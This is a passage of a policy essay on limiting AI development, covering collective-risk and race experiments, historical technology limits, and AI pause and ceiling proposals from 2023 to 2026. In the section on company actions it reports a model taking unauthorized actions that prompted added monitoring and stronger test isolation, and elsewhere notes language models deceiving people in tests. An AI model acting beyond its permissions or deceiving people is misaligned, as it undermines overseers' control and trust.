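Experiments can test whether real people behave as these models predict. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, everyone risked losing what they had left, with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10% depending on the group.

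A student who paid a fair share of €20 and saw the group succeed kept the other €20. A student who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 if the risk of losing the money was 90%, €20 if it was 50% and €36 if it was 10%. Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one of the ten facing 50% and none of the ten facing 10%. It made sense for the groups facing 10% to miss the target, since reaching it cost more than it was worth. The groups that failed at 90% would have kept more money by reaching the target, and they usually fell only a little short.

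Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested which kind of uncertainty makes cooperation harder. They put 400 students into groups of ten, where each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Each chip bought paid every group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

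Groups that knew the threshold was 150 chips avoided the loss eight times out of ten. When the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nearly every group bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss. On average, these groups proposed a target of 166 chips and pledged 158, but bought 77.

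Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the range of possible thresholds in a follow-up with 500 students, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

| Where the threshold could be | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
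| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The theory predicts the collapse between the second and third rows. If everyone else has bought enough chips to make the group completely safe, a student who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €0.95, which is the price minus the €0.05 the chip would have paid back. But each missing chip raises the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the width of the range. Cheating therefore raises the student's expected earnings when the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

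This makes a ceiling on AI harder to keep, because nobody knows at what capability AI would become uncontrollable, and guesses vary enormously. But the same formula predicts that people tolerate more uncertainty when they have more to lose. If the students had stood to lose €150, it predicts they would have cooperated with an uncertainty range of up to 158 chips. Extinction is a far greater loss than any in the experiments, but it deters decision-makers only if they believe that it could really happen and that their own restraint makes a difference.

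Measuring a threshold more precisely might help groups to meet it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested 240 people in groups of six. Some groups knew that they had to raise $120, and others knew only that the threshold was somewhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, or between $108 and $132. The study compared how many groups raised at least $120, the average threshold in every condition. Nine in ten did so when they knew the threshold, and three in ten when they knew only the original range. Learning the wider of the two new ranges raised this only to four in ten, while learning the narrower one raised it to seven in ten.

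With ten groups in each condition, the difference between three and seven could be due to chance. Groups with the narrow warning did pay significantly more in the second half of the game, but only two of the ten raised the $132 needed to be completely safe. The experiment suggests that measuring the danger helps only if the measurement is fairly precise, and that even then people may leave themselves no margin for error.

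Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne hoped that AI accidents would win support for a ban. A more recent experiment gives some reason to doubt this. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes a similar game, run by a team led by Manfred Milinski and Stefania Innocenti, in which some groups suffered smaller losses along the way if they had not yet paid enough. These groups paid more shortly before each possible loss but soon fell back, and they were no more successful overall. Whether a group succeeded depended much more on its members. About 40% of participants in this and other studies paid very little and relied on the others to make up the difference. Doing so was rational for the others as long as the target was within reach, but groups with too many free riders failed.

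### Experiments on races

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who got further won a prize, but a player who won or tied could lose everything. That risk rose with the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

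The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The state of the race did. When the two players were level and a player's own last move had been safe, that player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind were also more likely to take risks.

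This matches the theory, but the researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and a rival's move may not have caused the response. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a disaster with advanced AI could hurt everyone. Shared risk could make real developers more careful, because a rival's recklessness would endanger them too, or less careful, because they would bear only a small part of the harm.

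### Role-playing an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which two teams represent states, usually the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. Each turn, the teams secretly choose policies and research projects, and a facilitator decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

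Companies usually raced each other. They often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Teams stole each other's model weights and algorithms in almost every game, and they tended to split into national blocs. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Teams did negotiate agreements to slow down and focus on safety, usually after governments stepped in, but they found it hard to trust each other and deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

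At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so the players often knew the subject. But the evidence is limited, partly because the facilitators also designed the game, decided the results of the players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in their report forms for only 17 games. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk already. The games are useful for finding problems that a treaty should anticipate, such as theft, but they cannot show how likely a real treaty is to fail.

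### From students to states

Experiments with students can show what causes cooperation to fail, because researchers change one thing at a time. Barrett and Dannenberg's results are good evidence that an unclear threshold undermines voluntary restraint even when people agree on the goal.

These experiments are poor evidence about how often states and companies would cooperate. Cooperation was in some ways easier in the laboratory, where players had equal wealth, no history of conflict and exact knowledge of the odds. The leader of a company or country has to satisfy shareholders, voters or generals, and might gain enormously from winning. But the students also could not sign binding contracts, inspect each other or punish cheats, as governments can. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that a climate treaty use trade restrictions, so that staying out costs a country more than it saves. A failed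 student experiment therefore suggests that a limit needs enforcement, not that it is impossible.

### Seven earlier limits

The historical record shows how real limits have worked. The table compares seven of them.

| | What did people limit? | Who could check? | What did they give up? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some experiments that combine genes from different organisms | Funders and laboratory committees | Several months of research | Yes |
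| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Developing and stockpiling germ weapons | No inspectors | Weapons of doubtful military value | No, the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Nuclear test bans, 1963 and 1996 | Tests above ground, then all tests | Other countries, using sensors | Little in 1963, more in 1996 | Mostly |
| Human cloning and embryo editing | Producing cloned or genetically edited babies | Hospitals and national regulators | A medical option few people needed | Yes for cloning, as far as anyone knows, but not for editing |
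| Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1987 | Production and trade | Trading partners, and scientists sampling the air | Cheap chemicals that had substitutes | Yes, with some cheating |
| US gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | Federal money for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous | Government funders | A small number of projects | Yes, but only for work the government funded |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Creating bacteria from mirror-image molecules | Mainly funders so far | Distant and uncertain benefits | Too early to tell |

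In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because a modified bacterium might cause disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these into official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated. The early caution did not prevent the technology from producing benefits such as insulin made by modified bacteria, which American regulators approved in 1982.

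This conditional limit held because the scientists who feared the experiments were the ones doing them, and because most depended on the same funders. Competition still strained it. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the funders had not yet certified. The scientists at Asilomar also did not address biological weapons, and Soviet military researchers were soon using genetic engineering to make germs harder to treat.

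Those researchers were breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had helped to create. The treaty had no inspectors. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, partly behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Joy took the American decision to give up these weapons as his model for relinquishment. The decision was sensible, but it did not persuade the Soviet Union to follow, and some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

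Governments had more success with nuclear tests, which are hard to hide. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell an explosion from an earthquake. Its members largely complied, but France and China did not join, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

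The 1963 treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because both superpowers carried out hundreds of further tests underground. A limit can hold because it leaves people free to do what they most want. The 1996 treaty banning all tests has never formally come into force, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons in the 25 years after it opened for signature.

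The Montreal Protocol of 1987 asked companies to give up valuable products by limiting chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Only a few companies made most of them, and substitutes soon became available. The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join, as Barrett and Dannenberg recommend for climate treaties, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty covers. In 2018 scientists sampling the air noticed that someone was secretly producing one of them again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell quickly once the authorities acted.

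Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, though scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys in 2018. Many countries forbid human cloning, but it also has little appeal, because most cloned animal embryos die and a cloned child would offer parents little that they cannot get otherwise. Embryo editing is easier, and one scientist broke the limit on it. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls in China, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The punishment may have discouraged others, but the authorities caught him largely because he wanted to be famous for the work, and someone who wanted only the result would have kept it secret.

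In October 2014 the American government stopped funding new gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected fewer than two dozen projects, and officials later exempted some of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review process. The pause did not apply to other countries or to privately funded laboratories. Its scope was also hard to define, and people still argue over whether it should have covered coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that an American grant partly funded. A limit on dangerous AI capabilities would face similar arguments over which experiments count.

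Mirror life is the closest case to the precaution Jonas wanted, because scientists are trying to stop it well before anyone can build it. The molecules in living things have a consistent handedness, like a left or right glove. A bacterium built from mirror-image molecules might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working toward such cells, warned about this in the journal *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe, and thought that making one was probably at least a decade away. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs, so the limit gives up little. It will be tested if someone finds a profitable or military use for the bacteria.

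### The cases people forget

Seven cases are too few to give a success rate, and they are not a random sample. People remember technologies that exist and rarely think about the ones someone decided not to build, which makes technology look more inevitable than it is. According to Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), history has a surprising number of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought their development was inevitable. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis.

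In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) writes that people who fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity often respond by trying to build a safer one first. Grace thinks trying to prevent such machines from being built is at least as obvious a response, yet people rarely consider it.

A long list of abandoned technologies can mislead in the other direction, however, because people give up on technologies for many reasons. Gasoline cars may have beaten early electric cars partly because buyers thought gasoline cars were more manly, but early batteries were also poor, so the case is weak evidence about whether people would give up something that worked. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, looking for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because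 of harms to others. By this test, the Montreal Protocol is a better precedent than the absence of human clones.

Nobody knows how many technologies people considered limiting and then developed anyway, so even 160 confirmed cases of restraint would not show how often restraint works. The success rate would be 80% if there were 200 attempts, but 8% if there were 2,000. Secret violations also distort the record. A historian writing in 1975 would have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, and some of today's apparent successes may look different in 20 years. The collected cases can refute the claim that nobody ever holds back a valuable technology, but they cannot show that people will probably hold back AI.

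### What AI has in common with the limits that held

Where limits held, people generally gave up little or could switch to a substitute. Frontier AI is very different because companies and governments expect it to bring enormous profits, medical advances and military power. The temptation to cheat is therefore much closer to that of nuclear weapons than to that of mirror bacteria. Specialized AI tools could provide some of the same benefits, as new refrigerants did when they replaced chlorofluorocarbons, but they would not provide the military advantage.

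Where limits held, outsiders could also usually detect violations. AI is easier to monitor than germ weapons because large training runs need so many specialized chips. But a limit on AI would probably be harder to monitor than a ban on nuclear tests, because new algorithms and hidden internal models are much harder to detect than fallout. How well inspectors could check AI training depends on technical methods that are still under development.

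A limit is also easier to enforce when only a few organizations can break it. A handful of companies make the most advanced AI models and chips, a situation similar to the chemical industry's in 1987. This may change if the cost of matching today's models keeps falling. The number of parties who have to agree will probably grow, which is a reason to set a limit early, even a loose one.

AI has no agreed danger line, and the poker-chip experiments suggest that this is a serious weakness in a voluntary limit. Governments can address this by choosing an arbitrary but precise line. Nobody knew exactly how much fallout was acceptable in 1963, so the treaty banned all testing in certain places instead of setting a safe dose. Similarly, companies might disagree with the number chosen for a limit on training compute, but they could not easily dispute whether someone had exceeded it.

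Finally, the Montreal Protocol made joining more attractive than staying out, and AI treaties could try to do the same. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leading country shares other discoveries in exchange. In some circumstances, neither side would gain by breaking the pact. Access to advanced chips or medical AI could also be offered in exchange. Governments had made little use of such incentives by June 2026, when Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the United States and China.

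These comparisons suggest that a conditional limit on the largest training runs would be easier to keep than a permanent ban on superintelligence. One secret program could defeat a permanent ban, as with the Biological Weapons Convention. A ban would also ask people to give up far more than the Convention does, and it would need inspections, which the Convention never had. A conditional limit has more in common with Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol, because there are few developers, outsiders can observe at least part of what they do, and those who comply can still expect to benefit. At Asilomar, though, the people who feared the experiments were the ones who would have run them. Many AI researchers have similar fears about AI, but the companies they work for are also competing with each other.

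## Limits on AI proposed and tried since 2023

Since 2023, campaigners, company leaders and legislators have proposed AI limits of every form. Governments have enacted very few, and most restraint so far has been voluntary. The most explicit attempt to combine a ceiling with beneficial AI is *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

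| Proposal | What it limits | Who decides | What lifts it | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Companies, or governments if companies refuse | At least six months' work on safety rules | Existing models and other AI research |
| Statement of October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No named body | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | All other AI |
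| Aguirre's plan | Computing power for training and running AI | Governments | A deliberate choice by humanity, once it can control stronger systems | Powerful tools that people control |
| Amodei's proposed law | Using a new frontier model to build the next, and passing capability thresholds without better safety | Government agencies and testers they license | 60 to 90 days for the first, better safety for the second | Everything else, including safety research |
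| OpenAI's proposal | How far superintelligence exceeds people | Companies, through shared standards | Better safeguards and more capable people | Development below each threshold |
| Sanders bill, pause | Systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | A new federal department | The department's rules | Smaller systems |
| Sanders bill, ban | Superintelligence | Congress | Nothing | All other AI, subject to the department's rules |

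### Pauses with conditions

The March 2023 letter asked for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, according to the text quoted in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The letter's signers wanted developers to use the pause to write shared safety rules.

No leading company paused. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticized the letter. Elon Musk, who had signed it, launched an AI company, xAI, in July. Governments did not impose a moratorium either. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

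Company leaders have since made conditional offers to pause. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said something similar in February, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. These offers commit the companies to little because each depends on somebody else moving first. But Fudenberg and Koh's model would also predict such offers from firms that could either race or hold back, depending on what they expected of each other. A credible way to check on rivals might therefore be more useful than another declaration.

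The October 2025 statement replaced the letter's six-month minimum with a test of scientific consensus and public support. This is a better condition, since six months could pass without anyone learning anything. But the statement did not say who would judge whether a consensus existed, and many of the best-informed scientists work for companies that would profit from declaring one.

### Ceilings

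Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power that developers may use, for example at 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run one. The second cap equals the peak speed of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip that performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A computer running at the second cap would reach the training cap in about 116 days.

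The training cap limits how capable a model can become, and the running cap limits how fast it can work. A system that thinks hundreds of times faster than people do could act before anyone understood what it was doing. Governments could enforce both caps through law and through security features in the chips, similar to those in modern phones. Only a handful of companies make specialized AI chips, so inspectors would have few suppliers to watch.

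Below the caps, Aguirre wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI. He thinks the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence that matches or exceeds that of the best humans. Systems that lack at least one of these are easier to control. For example, a program that designs drugs could be superhuman at that task and do nothing else, while a general assistant could know a great deal but act only when a person approves. Aguirre expects such tools to transform medicine, science and education. A company that combined all three properties would face strict liability, so it would have to pay for any harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Companies that built more limited systems could get legal protection from this liability.

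The plan's ceiling could leave room for most of what people want from AI, if cures for major diseases don't require all three properties at once. Its weakness is that computing power measures none of the three. A cap could stop an enormous but harmless weather model and allow a small, efficient agent that works without supervision. Liability is supposed to cover such agents, but it works poorly for the worst disasters, because a company may not have enough money to compensate the victims and nobody could collect after extinction. Companies also have a strong incentive to make general tools more autonomous, since customers will pay for software that finishes a job by itself.

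Aguirre would let people build more powerful systems eventually, but only after they had developed the science and institutions to build them safely and humanity as a whole had decided to go ahead.

Besides its ceiling relative to people, OpenAI proposes a series of capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each one. The main question at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The proposal does not specify how far above people the ceiling should be and leaves that for society to decide. It also names no authority that could stop a company from ignoring the ceiling.

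### Speed limits

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers asked for the ability to slow down, which is a more modest request than a slowdown. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes the AI safety commentator Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it. Another commentator in the same discussion supported the idea but did not know how anyone would measure the speed of development.

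Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The November essay turned this into an outline for a law. Companies would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers could block unsafe models. The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each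 model before it helped build the next one.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei would also stop companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match. His plan therefore combines a speed limit with a conditional limit. The conditional limit could be much stricter than the speed limit if regulators set demanding thresholds.

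### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders introduced his bill in September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as any system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

The sponsors narrowed the first definition before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Their later announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed people across most domains. The change matters because some people would say today's models already match humans across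 a broad range of tasks.

The pause would cover many more systems, because it would apply to any model trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a hundredth of the number in Aguirre's example. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took about twice as many operations as the pause's threshold, so the pause would apply even to models of that size. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but only to decide which general-purpose models need extra testing and reporting.

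The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers could do nothing to meet this condition. The government could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by writing weak rules. Afterwards, companies would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. These requirements would put the burden of proof on developers.

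The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The deception criterion is broad, since researchers have repeatedly found language models deceiving people in tests. If officials applied it strictly, they could forbid most chatbots.

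Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban on AI advances a profound mistake. He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, improve productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). In response to such criticism, Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs. The bill leaves smaller, specialized tools alone, but the pause would delay any benefits that need larger models.

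People who violate Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the bill's sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump could veto any bill they pass.

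### What companies have actually done

Anthropic paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). One cause was an incident in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions. Anthropic used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which it tests models (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

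OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies held themselves to comparable standards.

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next generation of models. No accident had prompted the delay. The company moved the start from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve the models' alignment and protect them from theft. It also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. More than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work,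 joining dozens who had already moved. Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research, which makes up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. This is a trial version of Amodei's speed limit, but the wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one he wants Congress to require.

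The American government has mostly encouraged companies to check themselves. In September 2026, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to Amodei, the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In December, six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors could help enforce a limit if one existed, but hiring them does not stop anyone from training a more powerful model.

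### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy briefly imposed a stricter limit. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. The limit was conditional, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after it had explained its use of data more fully, given people a way to object and asked users to confirm their age.

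The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment, comparing programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries who still had access. They first studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians' use of tools for getting around internet restrictions rose significantly.

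Kreitmeir and Raschky later expanded the study to more than 36,000 users, and the results were more mixed. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks. It is therefore unclear how much harm the ban did, though the evidence that people evaded it is stronger. A four-week interruption of a four-month-old product is also weak evidence of the harm a longer one would do.

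A limit on training would be much harder to evade than Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Italians could get around the ban with a VPN, whereas a company training a frontier model in secret would need tens of thousands of chips and the electricity to run them. But the ban is good evidence that when a single country limits a service, people there will quickly turn to one that is still available abroad. If a country stopped its own companies from developing advanced AI, its citizens would probably use foreign models.

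### Rivals and China

Countries that limit AI on their own could also fall behind militarily. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins, and that America was far ahead of China. Amodei thinks the lead is smaller, with American companies rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He proposes slowing China down too, by restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and preventing the theft and copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

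Whether the lead is long enough depends on how much delay a limit causes. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of Amodei's speed limit (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). If Chinese companies kept up their pace, a delay of 126 days would use up about two thirds of a six-month lead, or a third of a twelve-month one. This is acceptable at the upper end of Amodei's range and risky at the lower end. Chinese companies also learn from American models, so they might slow down somewhat if the Americans did.

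An indefinite pause by the United States alone would eventually erase any lead it had. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Dario Amodei's warning about authoritarian states is an argument only against a unilateral pause, and wants him to say whether he would support one that included every country. Amodei also objects that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, but Mowshowitz finds little argument for the second claim in Amodei's essay.

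Sanders has urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping on a ban, and the bill would require the government to seek international agreements. Some of the bill's critics oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement, according to Casar. The American and Chinese governments have taken a first step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may help build the trust needed for a treaty with inspectors.

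American companies also compete with each other. The day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models. A law that applied to every American company would solve this part of the problem, which is the main reason Amodei wants one.

### Who would control the limit

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry controls the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Anthropic already does much of what Amodei wants the law to require, so the rules might cost its competitors more.

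Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes a more detailed version of this objection to the September essay. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks all three of his proposals benefit Anthropic. He is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf notes that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that power, he argues, would work beside people who earned perhaps five times as much, and many would apply for jobs at the companies they were checking. He compares this to the relationship between the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and its auditor Arthur Andersen.

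This is a strong objection to self-regulation but a weak one to limits in general, because Karpf himself wants the government to enforce rules more aggressively. Amodei's November plan partly answered it by adding mandatory tests and giving the government power to block models. His proposed rules would also exempt smaller companies. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would be a poor way to protect a market leader, since it would give the companies just behind time to catch up. The risk of capture is greater in details such as who chooses the tests and who pays the testers.

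The opposite worry is that officials would have too much power. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but ignored how to align the officials who could shut it down. A government could use its power over AI to punish a company for political reasons or keep the strongest systems for itself.

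Even if AI were left unregulated, power could still end up with a few companies. Aguirre expects advanced AI to concentrate power this way, and he warns that governments might take the companies over. The risk from officials depends heavily on how lawmakers write the limit. A fixed cap on training operations leaves little room for favoritism, whereas a ban on any system able to "deceive humans" would let officials choose whom to prosecute. Courts and a right of appeal would help. Letting states go further than federal law, as Amodei suggests, would also help, because no single regulator would then control all the rules.

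### Promises that companies can take back

Companies can abandon voluntary limits whenever they want. Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026). Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* had earlier suggested that companies set their own speed limits, with an exception if a clearly less careful competitor would overtake them. The exception is reasonable for any one company, but if every company thinks its rivals are less careful, none of them has to slow down.

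Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a company has kept its word. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that only Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. Its documents for investors had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, before Amodei presented it as an example to the industry. This also supports Anthropic's account, because a false statement to investors could have serious legal consequences.

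Embedded evaluators could check claims like these, but Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Governments also reverse their decisions, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rule. An act of Congress is harder to undo than a president's order or a company's policy, so it is the best of the three for a limit that has to last.

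### Is slowing down enough?

Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by saying that people must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Gould and Bostock's estimate gives this view some support. In their model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by 37 days, both less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for.

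The effect is small because a company can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Under a linear extrapolation of the two estimates, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a waiting period of about six months. Regulators could instead slow research directly by limiting the computing power companies use for it, or rely on Amodei's capability thresholds.

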